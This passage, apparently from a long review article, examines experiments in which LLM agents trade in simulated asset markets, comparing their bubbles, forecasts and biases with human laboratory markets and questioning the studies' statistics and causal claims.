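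The ban did matter in the March market. In round 16, with the price at $114.95, one value investor wrote that the share was overvalued and that it should sell, but it had no shares left. The optimists received 85% of the dividends paid during the run, so they must have held most of the shares most of the time. Including value investors in a market does not guarantee a correction if they can sell all their shares early and are then unable to sell more.

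In the November slides, Lopez-Lira presents a market that permits short selling. Three aggressive short sellers start with no shares and can borrow from a pool of 50,000 for a fee of 1% a round. They face two optimists, and the price opens at $45. The effect of the ban on short selling can't be determined from this run, because the traders, opening price and dividend also changed. The slides' fundamental value of $28 is also doubtful, because their base dividend of $0.20 would make the share worth only $4 at the usual 5% interest rate.

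### Too few rounds

A price has to drop by about 4.5% a round to fall from $56 to $28 in 15 rounds. Rising from $14 to $28 in the same time takes about 4.7% a round, and the price in the other market came close to doing so. In the worked example, the price reached $28 in a single round. Fifteen rounds were therefore enough for a correction if somebody wanted to make one.

In the March draft, the share cost $114.95 in round 16 of 20, more than four times its value, and ended the run at about $28. Lopez-Lira calls this correction gradual, but almost all of it must have happened in the last few rounds. A researcher who stopped at round 15 would have reported that the share stayed overpriced.

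The timing suggests that the buy-back at $28 caused the fall, because agents lose the hope of reselling at a high price as the final round approaches. The market that opened at $56 had no buy-back, and Lopez-Lira valued each agent's remaining shares at the last market price, so an agent lost nothing in the final accounts by holding an overpriced share to the end. More rounds might not have brought the price down in such a market. Lopez-Lira designed 20-round versions with a buy-back, opening at $35 and $21, but reports no results for them.

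The run that started at $14 may also have been too short, with the price still rising when it reached $28 and trading stopped. Optimists who think a share is worth $40 or more should keep buying at $28, and their starting cash of $2,000,000 would pay for about 71,000 shares at that price. The market makers owned more shares than that, but their instructions were to ask for slightly more than the current price, so continued buying would have pushed the price up.

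The population and anchoring therefore seem the most likely explanations for the $56 market, and both could easily have contributed. Only runs that change one feature at a time could separate their effects.

### Following instructions at a loss

Lopez-Lira's March draft gives the clearest figures on agents following their instructions even at a loss. In the same market, 91.4% of the optimists' decisions were to buy, compared with 34.2% for contrarians and 2.1% for value investors. In round 16, an optimist bought 50 shares at $114.95, shortly before the organisers were due to buy them back at $28. Its stated reason was that the share was worth $280. Its prompt included the line "Stay convinced prices will rise, even after drops."

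The agent followed its instructions and made a terrible trade, but this doesn't show that the model was indifferent to money. The agent wrote that it wanted to benefit from the coming price rise, so it may have been trying to make a profit based on a false belief from the prompt. A better test would be to tell an agent to maximise its wealth, give it a strategy that clearly loses money and see which instruction it abandons. Lopez-Lira reports no such test.

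These agents are rational in the sense that they follow their instructions. In the $56 market, only the two speculators had a general instruction to profit from market inefficiencies. Lopez-Lira instructed the market makers to earn money from the gap between bids and asks, "not from directional price movement", and told the optimists that the share was undervalued. He does not print the default investors' prompt. Most of these agents could follow their instructions perfectly without ever pushing the price towards $28, so their obedience gives no reason to expect an accurate price.

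Instructions can also change behaviour that looks like a fixed trait of the model. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with LLMs in place of people. The LLMs relied mainly on private information and followed the crowd less than people do. Explicit guidance, however, could make them herd when herding was the best choice.

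In the message experiment in Lopez-Lira's slides, the instructions themselves favoured herding. Two influencers posted that a share looked cheap at $28, which was its correct price. Four herd followers repeated the message and bought, and the price reached $30.80 by round 2. The influencers then called the share overvalued, the followers changed their minds, and the price fell, but the two value investors had sold near the top.

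The influencers wrote in their reasons that they wanted to encourage others to sell. But Lopez-Lira had assigned some agents to manipulate the market and others to be easily influenced, so the run does not show that LLM agents would behave in these ways without such roles. The slides attribute the fall to the renewed influence of fundamentals, although the influencers' change of message explains it at least as well.

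Evidence from live markets supports part of the finding about instructions. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, studied several hundred agents that users had set up to trade cryptocurrency and other contracts, mostly with simulated money at live prices. In July 2026, nearly all the active agents ran on Qwen3.7-plus. When a user's instructions specified leverage (the size of a position relative to the money behind it), the agent's actual leverage followed closely, with a correlation of 0.84. The agents lost about $217,000 in seven weeks, but this doesn't show that following instructions caused the losses, since the agents also had no skill at predicting prices.

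Barton and colleagues also found limits to what a prompt can control. Agents often stated how far the price could move before they lost their position, but they did not take smaller positions as a result. When users' written instructions conflicted with their slider settings, agents in this system often followed the text, whereas those in an earlier system by the same company followed the sliders. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six models on real stock prices and found that rules in the prompt changed how much the agents invested but not which shares they bought.

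## Markets of LLM traders that stayed near value where human markets did not

People also overprice shares whose value they could easily calculate. *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (Smith, Suchanek and Williams, 1988) reports on 22 laboratory markets in which volunteers traded a share for 15 or 30 periods. Every share paid the same random dividend, and all the traders knew the odds. In 14 of the markets, the price rose above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed.

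The traders knew the odds but not how others would act, so buying above value in the hope of reselling could still be sensible. Smith and colleagues also found that prices tended to rise after periods when bids outnumbered offers, and that bubbles became less common as traders gained experience. Porter and Smith later reported in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that traders had traded at fundamental value only after gaining experience together as the same group.

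Bubbles in the original design are harder to interpret because the share loses value every period as fewer dividends remain. For example, a share that pays an average of 1 per period is worth 15 at the start of a 15-period market and only 1 in the last period. A trader who assumes that prices should stay roughly where they are will overpay without intending to speculate.

Later experimenters removed this problem by paying interest on cash and buying back the asset at the end, which keeps its value constant. Holt, Porzio and Song (2017) used such a design in *Price bubbles, gender, and expectations in experimental asset markets* and still found "pervasive" bubbles. All-male and all-female groups produced bubbles of similar size, but in a separate check with a declining value, all-male groups produced larger ones. An apparent trait of the traders can therefore depend on the design of the market.

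### Twenty copies of one model

Henning and colleagues ran 19 human markets with this constant-value design and a total of 342 participants. Every trader's screen showed the buy-back price of 14 throughout, but the market price averaged 31.31 and reached 102 in one market.

Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six LLMs, all from 2024 or earlier. In each market, 20 copies of one model traded for 30 rounds after three practice rounds. Each agent started with 4 shares and 100 in cash and had instructions to maximise its total earnings. The agents had no assigned beliefs or strategies, unlike the optimists in Lopez-Lira's markets.

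The agents could have afforded a bubble as large as those in the human markets. They began with 25 in cash for every share, and interest and dividends would have raised this to about 155 by the end.

To measure mispricing, Henning and colleagues subtracted 14 from the price in each round, squared the result and took the average. A price of 15 in every round gives a mean squared deviation of 1. A price of 14 in 29 rounds and 24 in the remaining one gives 3.3, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight.

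| Traders | Mean squared deviation | Average price | Price range | Typical price path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 14.65 | 13–20 | Close to value |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 14.94 | 14–20 | Close to value, mostly at 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 13.43 | 7–20 | Fell below value, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 15.17 | 12–20 | Small bubble, then a fall below value |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 18.17 | 14–22 | Bubble and crash |
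| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 16.48 | 14–20 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People | 429.80 | 31.31 | 12–102 | Bubble and crash |

The mean squared deviation of 26.37 for GPT-3.5 does not fit the study's other statistics. Prices in the GPT-3.5 markets averaged 16.48 with a standard deviation of 0.92, which implies a mean squared deviation of about 7. If those price statistics are right, Grok-2's markets were the furthest from value.

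The published human figure, by contrast, is too low. Henning and colleagues calculated it from the average price across all 19 markets, and averaging cancels some of the ups and downs. The mean and spread of the individual human prices imply a figure of about 570, so the difference between people and these LLMs is larger than in the published comparison.

Gemini 1.5 Pro made the strangest mistake by not buying more shares at a price of 7. At that price, the average dividend of 0.70 is a return of 10% per round, twice what cash earns, and the organisers would eventually pay 14 for the share. Any agent with cash should have bought. Three quarters of the agents' ten-round forecasts were 14 or higher, so most agents seem to have expected the price to recover, but they didn't bid enough to raise it sooner. Henning and colleagues suggest that the model may not have understood the task.

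GPT-3.5's orders also did not fit its forecasts well. On average, its agents expected a price of 19.92 two rounds ahead. An agent with that forecast could pay up to 19.37 and expect to do at least as well as by holding cash, but the average price was only 16.48. The bubble would probably have been larger if the agents had acted fully on their forecasts, so a price can stay fairly close to value partly because traders fail to act on poor forecasts.

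Henning and colleagues compared each model's trading with three hypotheses: rational, human-like and erratic. They classed only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as closest to rational. Grok-2, Mistral Large and GPT-3.5 were closest to human-like, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to erratic. The paper's summary nevertheless describes LLMs as generally "textbook-rational". All six models did, however, produce much smaller bubbles than humans.

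The human-like label depends mainly on the shape of the price path. Henning and colleagues measured this by correlating each model's prices with the average human price, which gave 0.56 for Grok-2 and 0.49 for GPT-3.5. Correlation ignores the size of price swings, so a price that goes from 14 to 16 and back can correlate perfectly with one that goes from 14 to 60 and back. They also labeled Mistral Large human-like, despite a correlation of -0.11, because its price rose and crashed too.

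### Six models in one market

Henning and colleagues then put all six models in the same market, with four agents running on each. In two of three runs, the price stayed near 14. In the third, there was a bubble like those in human markets but with a lower peak, and trading increased towards the end, as it does among people.

They conclude that even seemingly rational agents can occasionally produce a bubble. But half of the 24 agents ran on Grok-2, Mistral Large or GPT-3.5, which had all pushed prices above value in their own markets. The more rational agents may not have started the bubble, though they failed to stop it. The eight agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o began with 32 of the 96 shares and could not sell short, which limited how far they could push the price down.

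No model earned much more than the others. Average final holdings ranged from 668.51 for Grok-2 to 689.56 for Mistral Large. Trading only moves cash and shares between agents, and all started with the same amounts, so an agent that never traded would have ended with the overall average of about 679. The best model beat that by less than 2%.

Henning and colleagues take the narrow spread of final holdings in LLM markets as a sign that the agents' strategies varied less than people's. The spread is weak evidence for this, because a trade at the asset's value of 14 leaves both sides with the same expected wealth as before. As long as the price stayed near value, agents with very different strategies would finish with similar wealth.

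### Three tests of a forecast

Prices can stay near value even when traders forecast poorly, so Henning and colleagues also tested the forecasts. They defined the error as the actual price minus the forecast, tested whether each agent met three conditions that should hold under rational expectations, and reported the share of agents that passed.

Forecasts with large errors can pass the test for bias if the errors average out to zero. Mistral Large's errors for the current round averaged 0.00, although some of its forecasts were 4 units too high and others 4 units too low.

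The test for autocorrelation asks whether one error helps to predict the next:

error this round = a + b × error last round

An agent passes if *b* is not significantly different from zero. This test can catch errors that the test for bias misses. In the human markets of Holt and colleagues, forecasts tended to be too low while prices were rising and too high while prices were falling. Over a whole bubble, such errors could average zero even though each one resembles the one before it.

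The third test asks whether errors are related to the forecasts themselves:

error = a + b × forecast

Again, *b* should be zero. If an agent's high forecasts tend to be too high, it could do better by moderating them.

| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Price close to value | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 |
| No bias, current round | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 |
| No autocorrelation | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2 |
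| Errors unrelated to forecasts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |

A different model did best on each test. GPT-3.5 did worst on bias (the paper gives its average overestimate as both 2.41 and 1.54) but best on autocorrelation. This is possible because the constant *a* absorbs a steady bias. An agent that always guesses about two units too high, with some random variation, fails the bias test but passes the autocorrelation test.

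GPT-4o's poor result on the third test may be a side effect of its stable market, where at least half of the prices were exactly 15. When the price is always 15, a forecast of 16 is too high by one and a forecast of 17 is too high by two, so higher forecasts always go with larger overestimates. An agent can then fail the test because of small changes in its forecasts, even if they are all nearly right.

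An agent can also pass these tests while forecasting poorly, because with at most 30 rounds per agent, erratic errors can hide a real bias or pattern. A researcher who calls a model rational based on these tests has to say which test it passed and how far its forecasts were from the actual price.

Saxena and colleagues use a stricter test for bias, which requires both *a* and *b* in the last equation to be zero. In their forecasting market, 81% of agents running on GPT-4.1 (a 2025 model) failed this test, so their forecasts were biased even though the price was right on average.

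### How far the comparison with people goes

Henning and colleagues conclude that LLMs do not mimic human markets and warn against using them in place of people, even to try out an experiment. They presented the same conclusion in January 2026 at the American Economic Association session *Large Language Models in Experimental Economics*. The evidence for the warning is strong for these six models. No price in any single-model market exceeded 22, whereas a quarter of the human prices were 40 or higher. Hansen and Lee's finding that LLMs herd less than people also supports the warning.

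The claim that LLMs are more rational than people is harder to judge, because the conditions differed slightly. People had 20 seconds to enter their orders and 30 seconds for their forecasts, and also had to choose between lotteries in every round. They could take part if they answered at least one of five quiz questions correctly. The LLM agents had no such time limits or extra task. Their prompt also included a warning that other traders "may not always make optimal decisions", which the instruction video for people did not. The warning probably did not cause the calmer prices, since doubts about other traders are a reason to speculate.

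The human traders were also new to the market, apart from three practice rounds. Given Porter and Smith's findings, groups that had already traded together would be a harder benchmark for LLMs to beat. LLMs may even have a kind of second-hand experience because, as Ouyang and Sui point out, LLM training data includes finance textbooks and accounts of the Smith, Suchanek and Williams experiments.

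Three runs per model is a small sample. A model whose markets form a bubble half of the time would produce three calm runs one time in eight. The 60 agents in those runs are not 60 independent tests, because agents in the same market respond to the same prices. The runs show that bubbles as large as the human ones were not typical of these models, but they are too few to rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet above GPT-4o. For the mixed market, one bubble in three runs would be unsurprising whether the true rate was 10% or 70%.

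Later results suggest that the number of runs matters most in mixed markets. In a forecasting experiment by Saxena and colleagues, 14 of the 15 models either always formed a bubble in single-model markets or never did. One mixed market, however, formed a bubble in about half of 50 runs. Some single-model markets had bubbles every time, and Saxena and colleagues challenge the conclusion that LLMs produce stable prices.

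The two models that came closest to value, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, do not always stay near it. Ouyang and Sui ran nearly the same call auction for 20 rounds and told the agents in the prompt that the share was worth exactly 14. The mean squared deviation was still 18.5 for Claude and 27.6 for GPT-4o, more than 30 times what Henning and colleagues found. The two studies used different prompts and numbers of rounds, and neither shows which difference, if any, was responsible.

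## How traders' extrapolation became bubbles in a call auction

In their April 2026 study, Ouyang and Sui largely ruled out misjudged value as a cause of overpricing, because their prompt told the agents that a share was worth 14 and how that value was calculated. They also described each agent as a rational trader whose only goal was to finish with as much cash as possible. Averaged over all their markets, the price still rose above 14 in the early rounds and later fell back, and trading was heaviest near the peak.

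The fourteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them all. Single-model markets had 20 agents and mixed markets had 24. Each market ran for 20 rounds after three practice rounds. Each round, an agent saw the prices, volumes and dividends from the last three rounds, along with its own cash, shares and recent trades. It also saw the two files it had written for itself. Agents could not borrow or sell short.

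### How the auction sets a price

Xia and colleagues note that real exchanges use call auctions at the open, at the close and after volatility interruptions. Henning and colleagues, whose market design Ouyang and Sui adopted, published the algorithm that sets the price. For each price in the orders, it adds up the shares that buyers want at that price or higher and the shares that sellers offer at that price or lower. The smaller total is the number of shares that can trade at that price. The algorithm picks the price at which the most shares can trade and rounds it down to a whole number.

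Suppose buyers bid for 5 shares at 17, 10 at 16 and 10 at 14, while sellers offer 8 shares at 15, 7 at 16 and 10 at 18.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 17 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 18 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

The price is 16, and all 15 shares trade at 16, including those with bids at 17 or offers at 15.

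The published rule does not specify how to break ties between prices. If buyers want 30 shares at 16 and the only offer is one share at 15, one share can trade at either price. A program that picks the lower price reports 15, although buyers bidding 16 got only one of the 30 shares they wanted. The price can then reflect the unmet demand only in later rounds.

When nothing trades, the program reports the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer as the price, which can also mislead agents. If the highest bid is 14 and the lowest offer is 20, the midpoint is 17. If the previous price was 16, agents see a 6% rise in the next round's market history, although nobody was willing to pay more than 14. An agent that expects rises to continue may then raise its forecast and its bid, which can lead to real trades at higher prices. Very low bids can start a fall in the same way. The history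 also shows a volume of zero, so a careful agent could ignore the midpoint. Researchers could measure the midpoint's influence by checking whether forecasts respond less to price changes in rounds without trades than in rounds with them.

Henning and colleagues also limited how far a midpoint could jump. Their human traders could only place orders within 20% of the last price, and their LLM agents had a minimum and maximum price too. Ouyang and Sui's order form only requires the price to be a whole number above zero, which may be one reason the same models mispriced the share so much more in their study.

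### From a price rise to a higher forecast

Ouyang and Sui estimated how an agent's forecast depended on the last four price changes. Forecasts and price changes are both in percentages, so a coefficient of 0.608 means that the forecast is about 6% higher after a 10% price rise. If the price has just risen from 20 to 22, the forecast is 1.3 units higher.

| Price change | Current round | Two rounds ahead | Five rounds ahead | Ten rounds ahead |
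|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0.121 | 0.392 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| One round earlier | 0.219 | 0.471 | 0.601 | 0.565 |
| Two rounds earlier | 0.189 | 0.356 | 0.434 | 0.316 |
| Three rounds earlier | 0.109 | 0.212 | 0.235 | 0.084 |

Ouyang and Sui conclude from the top row that the agents turn short-term trends into long-term ones. But a forecast for ten rounds ahead covers more rounds than one for the current round, so the coefficient should grow somewhat anyway. If agents expected 12.1% of the latest rise to repeat in each of ten rounds, the last coefficient would be about 1.2, twice the actual figure. Agents also seem to expect the trend to turn. After four rises of 10% in a row, the coefficients add up to a forecast 18% higher for five rounds ahead but only 16% higher for ten. Part of this drop may come from late rounds, when the round being forecast comes after the buy-back at 14.

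Older price changes tend to matter less, which Ouyang and Sui compare to fading human memory. A simpler explanation is that the prompt showed only three past prices, enough to calculate two changes, so an agent could know about older changes only from its own files.

Extrapolating is not always a mistake. If price rises in these markets tend to continue for a round or two, an agent is right to forecast another rise, even though the share's value never changes. To show that the agents' forecasts were wrong, researchers would have to compare them with later prices.

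LLMs also extrapolate outside a market. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) gave invented financial data to four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt described a rational investor, the agents carried 44% of a recent unusual return into their forecast. When it described someone who believes that trends persist, they carried 88%. Yee and Koh estimate that people carry 60%. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, agents trading on historical stock prices sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late. Extrapolators would do this, but overcautious traders might too.

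Yee and Koh then put the 88% figure into a simple simulated market and obtained price trends that later reversed. But its traders extrapolate changes in the asset's value, not in its price. In a market like Ouyang and Sui's, where the value is always 14, they would have nothing to extrapolate, so a bubble there requires traders who react to the price itself.

### From a forecast to an order

An agent with a higher forecast was more likely to buy more shares than it sold. If its forecast return for the current round was 10 percentage points higher, its chance of doing so was 6.6 points higher. For a ten-round forecast, the difference was 2.2 points.

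Ouyang and Sui base their claim that human investors follow their forecasts less closely on Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues' *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021). *Five Facts* found that changes in investors' beliefs did not predict when they traded, but did affect the direction and size of their trades. According to *How Strongly Do Expectations about Returns Affect Portfolio Choice?* (2019), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an earlier version, investors put about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio into stocks when they expect a return 1 percentage point higher.

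These numbers can't be compared with Ouyang and Sui's, because one set measures portfolio shares and the other measures the chance of buying. The program also prompts every agent for orders in every round, while human investors may not look at their accounts for months. The people in Henning and colleagues' markets would be a fairer comparison, since they also gave forecasts and could place orders in every round.

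It is also unclear whether the forecasts cause the orders, as Ouyang and Sui suggest. In their reply form, the agent describes and justifies its planned orders before it gives any forecast, so the plan may shape both the forecast and the final orders. Researchers could test this by reordering the form, or by replacing the agent's forecast with another number before it writes its order.

LLMs do not always act on their stated beliefs. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, asked models to choose between a safe and a risky asset after showing them irrelevant images. Positive images made risky choices 16.8 percentage points more common but hardly changed the models' stated probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also reports actions that do not fit stated probabilities, though more capable models were more consistent. In *The belief-action gap in language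 model agents* (2026), agents navigating simple grid worlds sometimes seemed to have the information they needed but still chose the wrong action. A close link between forecasts and orders in one market may therefore not hold for other models or prompts.

### From orders back to the price

To check whether excess bids predict price rises, as in Smith and colleagues' human markets, Ouyang and Sui used

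price change = a + b × (bids − offers in the previous round)

and estimated *b* at 0.0149, so 100 more bids than offers went with a rise of about 1.50 in the next round. Other versions of the calculation gave values between 0.008 and 0.018. Some of this pattern may come from the auction, because a tie that leaves many buyers without shares can delay a price rise by a round.

This completes the positive feedback loop that Ouyang and Sui propose, in which each price rise makes the forecasts look correct and leads to even higher forecasts.

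Each link is statistically clear, but multiplying the published numbers gives a very weak loop. A 10% price rise increases the ten-round forecast by about 6%, which makes an agent 1.3 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer. Among 20 agents, that means one extra buyer about every four rounds. This would hardly move the price, since even an excess of 100 bids goes with a rise of only 1.50.

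The bubbles probably grew mainly through the prices that agents named in their orders. If all traders raise their bids and offers by 1, the market price rises by 1 without any change in the number of buyers. Traders who forecast higher prices have a reason to do this, because they expect to resell for more. Testing whether agents were net buyers would miss this effect. A better test would measure how much an agent's bid rises when its forecast rises.

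### The same trait in calm markets and bubbles

The fourteen models produced very different markets. The table shows the mean squared deviation from 14 for ten of them.

| Model | Single-model markets | Mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.25 | 3.7 |
| Grok 3 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 29.9 |
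| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 106.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 99.8 |

The figure for Llama 3.1 70B is what a constant price of about 24.70 would give. With Llama 3.3 70B, a later Meta model of the same size, the price almost never left 14. Newer models did not always produce steadier prices, as the two versions of Claude show. Mixing models halved the mispricing for GPT-4o Mini but reduced it only slightly for Llama 3.1 70B.

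Ouyang and Sui report that agents extrapolated across this whole range, so knowing that a model extrapolates is not enough to predict how its market will behave. An agent that expects recent price changes to continue forecasts no change if the price has not moved. In a market that starts at 14 and stays there, it behaves like an agent that trusts the fundamental value. Extrapolation enlarges a price movement, but something else has to start it, such as a few optimistic bids or a high midpoint in a round without trades.

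The evidence for extrapolation is weakest for the models with the calmest markets, because they had almost no price changes to react to. Ouyang and Sui also give one set of coefficients for all fourteen models together, so the coefficients don't show whether some models extrapolate more strongly than others. Such differences could explain some of the variation between their markets.

In the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B markets, the agents can hardly have traded at all, because the reported variance in wealth between them was 0.00. Agents that trade end up with different numbers of shares, and random dividends then make their wealth differ. The price of 14 was probably the midpoint of unmatched orders most of the time, for example between bids at 13 and offers at 15. Trading so little is sensible, since traders who agree on a share's value have little reason to trade. But a price of 14 reached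 this way doesn't show that the agents corrected mispricing, or that they could bring down a price that was already too high.

### Do the agents sell winners too early?

Many investors sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value, a habit known as the disposition effect. It is a mistake if the purchase price is their only reason, because what they paid does not affect what the share will earn.

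Ouyang and Sui's agents show a disposition effect that is statistically clear but small, though the paper describes it as pronounced. Agents were 5.0 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when they held a gain, meaning that the last price was above their average purchase price. The difference was 3.9 points after allowing for differences between rounds and between markets.

Ouyang and Sui treated an agent's starting shares as if it had bought them at 14, which is also the fundamental value. Until the agent buys more, its shares show a gain exactly when they are overpriced. An agent that ignored its purchase price and sensibly sold above 14 would therefore appear to have the disposition effect, so the apparent effect may not be a bias.

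Ouyang and Sui's analysis deals with only part of this problem. When they controlled for the agents' forecasts, the effect fell from 5.0 to 1.6 points in the simpler version and from 3.9 to 3.3 in the other. This helps rule out the possibility that agents sell because they expect the price to fall. But an agent may expect the price to rise for a few more rounds and still sell because it is sure of getting only 14 at the end. They did not control for the gap between the current price and 14, which they would need to do to rule out this motive too.

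A better test would compare agents in the same round of the same market. Suppose the price is 17 and two agents have similar forecasts and holdings, but one paid 14 on average and the other paid 19. Future dividends are the same for both, so if the agent that paid 14 is more likely to sell, its purchase price is probably affecting its decision.

*Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* describes another option, a task that Weber and Camerer developed in 1998. Each asset has a fixed but unknown chance of rising in any round, so past rises are a sign of a good asset, and a sensible trader should keep winners and sell losers. The bias leads to the opposite decisions in this task, whereas in Ouyang and Sui's market it often leads to the sensible one.

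Tests of single agents have given conflicting results about the effect. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) presented models with a share bought at 300 and asked for one order. GPT-4o sold in 97 of 100 trials when the price had risen to a new high and bought in 90 of 100 when it had fallen to a new low. The prompt did not include a fundamental value, so the model may have taken 300 as a sign of what the share was worth. The model also had to explain its emotions, which may have encouraged human-like answers.

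By contrast, Yee and Koh report almost no disposition effect in models that included GPT-4o, with a ratio of 0.06 against 1.60 for people. This is puzzling because the usual ratio is the share of winners sold divided by the share of losers sold, which is 1 for a trader without the bias. If they used that ratio, 0.06 would mean that the models strongly preferred to sell losers.

In people, the disposition effect can come from poor forecasts as well as from a dislike of taking losses. *Irrational beliefs may drive the disposition effect* tested 237 finance professionals and found that 34% showed the effect, mainly because they did not update their beliefs enough after news about their asset. Controlling for forecasts, as Ouyang and Sui did, could therefore remove part of a real disposition effect along with the sensible selling.

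### What the agents wrote during bubbles

Ouyang and Sui used a DeepSeek model to score the agents' plans and insights from 0 to 1 on twenty ideas from research on bubbles. They then compared rounds where the price was above 14 to the other rounds.

The idea of buying an overpriced share to resell it at a higher price showed the largest difference, scoring about 0.2 higher in rounds above 14. Following price trends scored about 0.18 higher. Worry about when other traders would sell, which is central to Abreu and Brunnermeier's theory, scored less than 0.05 higher. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the agents often knew the share was overpriced and bought it on purpose.

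This fits a market in which every agent has been told the value, but the scores are weak evidence about cause. The agents had already seen high prices when they wrote these texts, and they would have had little reason to write about reselling an overpriced share if the price had been 14. The DeepSeek model also received the price, the fundamental value and recent returns with each text, so it may have rated a text as more speculative because these figures showed that the share was overpriced. Ouyang and Sui could check this by repeating the scoring with the prices hidden.

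### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

The strongest evidence about cause comes from an experiment in which Ouyang and Sui changed the prompts. For each of the twenty ideas, they wrote one instruction that encouraged it and one that discouraged it, and they gave every agent in a market the same instruction.

The paper describes the results as changes in the agents' reasoning, but the figures are almost certainly average market prices. The baseline is 16.96 for all twenty ideas, and reasoning scores only go up to 1.

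| Idea in the instruction | Price when encouraged | Price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Following price trends over news | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Selling winners and keeping losers | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Fearing losses more than valuing gains | 14.09 | 16.80 |

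Without any added instruction, the average price was 2.96 above value. Discouraging extrapolation cut this gap by three quarters, more than any other instruction that discouraged a behavior. Encouraging trend-following nearly tripled the original gap. Encouraging extrapolation also raised the price, but the results varied so much that the increase could be due to chance.

These results show that a prompt can cause or prevent a bubble, but they show less clearly what caused the original ones. The agents' texts scored practically the same on the belief that "this time is different" whether or not the price was above 14, so it probably did not drive the original bubbles. Yet encouraging this belief raised the price more than any other instruction did, and discouraging it lowered the price by 2.04.

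All twenty discouraging instructions lowered the average price, though many of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. Ouyang and Sui designed these instructions to direct agents away from a particular idea and towards fundamentals, statistical discipline and risk control. The reminder about fundamentals may have caused much of the fall in prices. A control instruction that contained only this reminder would show how much the rest added.

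Making agents less rational sometimes brought the price closer to the share's value. When Ouyang and Sui encouraged fear of losses, the average price fell to 14.09, closer to value than under any instruction that discouraged a bias. An average can hide large swings, but the result makes sense because a trader who fears losses avoids paying 20 for a share that will end at 14. Describing Yee and Koh's agents as loss-averse raised the weight they gave losses relative to gains from 1.12 to 3.00, compared with about 2.25 for people.

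Encouraging agents to sell winners also seemed to lower the price, though this could be due to chance. Selling after a rise puts more shares on the market just when buyers want them. So if the agents do have a disposition effect, it probably restrains bubbles.

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require stabilising instructions in the prompts of commercial trading agents. In their experiment every agent received the same instruction, so we don't know what would happen if only some did. Agents without it might keep following trends, and in De Long and colleagues' model, trend-following gives even well-informed traders a reason to push the price up.

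## A forecasting market in which adapting to others paid and could raise volatility

Ouyang and Sui's agents both made forecasts and placed orders, so it is hard to tell how much of a bubble came from the forecasts and how much from the orders. In an April 2026 study by Saxena and colleagues, six LLM agents forecast a share price for 50 rounds but placed no orders, and a formula turned their forecasts into the price. The 15 models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since surpassed even the strongest of them.

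### The human experiment behind the design

The design and most of the instructions come from an experiment with people reported in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008), by Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues. Each participant advises a pension fund by forecasting the share price. Participants know that the dividend averages 3 and that cash earns 5%, so they can work out that the share is worth 60. They know that a higher forecast makes their fund buy more shares. They don't know the price formula, how many other participants there are or what the others forecast.

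For this share, the price formula introduced earlier is equivalent to

price now − 60 = (average forecast − 60) / 1.05

The price is therefore always about 95% as far from the value of 60 as the average forecast is. This pulls the price towards 60, but so weakly that almost any forecast the group agrees on will be nearly correct.

Advisers earn points for accuracy:

points = 1,300 − (1,300 / 49) × error², but never less than zero

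A forecast error of 1 earns 1,273 points, an error of 5 earns 637, and an error of 7 or more earns nothing. Hüsler, Sornette and Hommes (2012) point out in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* that this scoring rewards people more for predicting each other's forecasts than for calculating the share's value.

Five of the six human groups produced bubbles, with prices of up to fifteen times the share's value. To check whether a few irrational people had caused the bubbles, Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with groups of 21 to 32 in *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*. Six of their seven groups also produced large bubbles, and nobody in those six earned more than €3.60 of a possible €25 for their forecasts.

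The size of the bubbles depends partly on a limit the experimenters chose. Forecasts can't exceed 1,000, which people discover only when they try to enter a higher number. In similar experiments with a limit of 100, prices often swung up and down. Long-lasting bubbles became typical with the higher limit, according to *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* (Anufriev and Hommes, 2012).

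### Older models under two opposite rules

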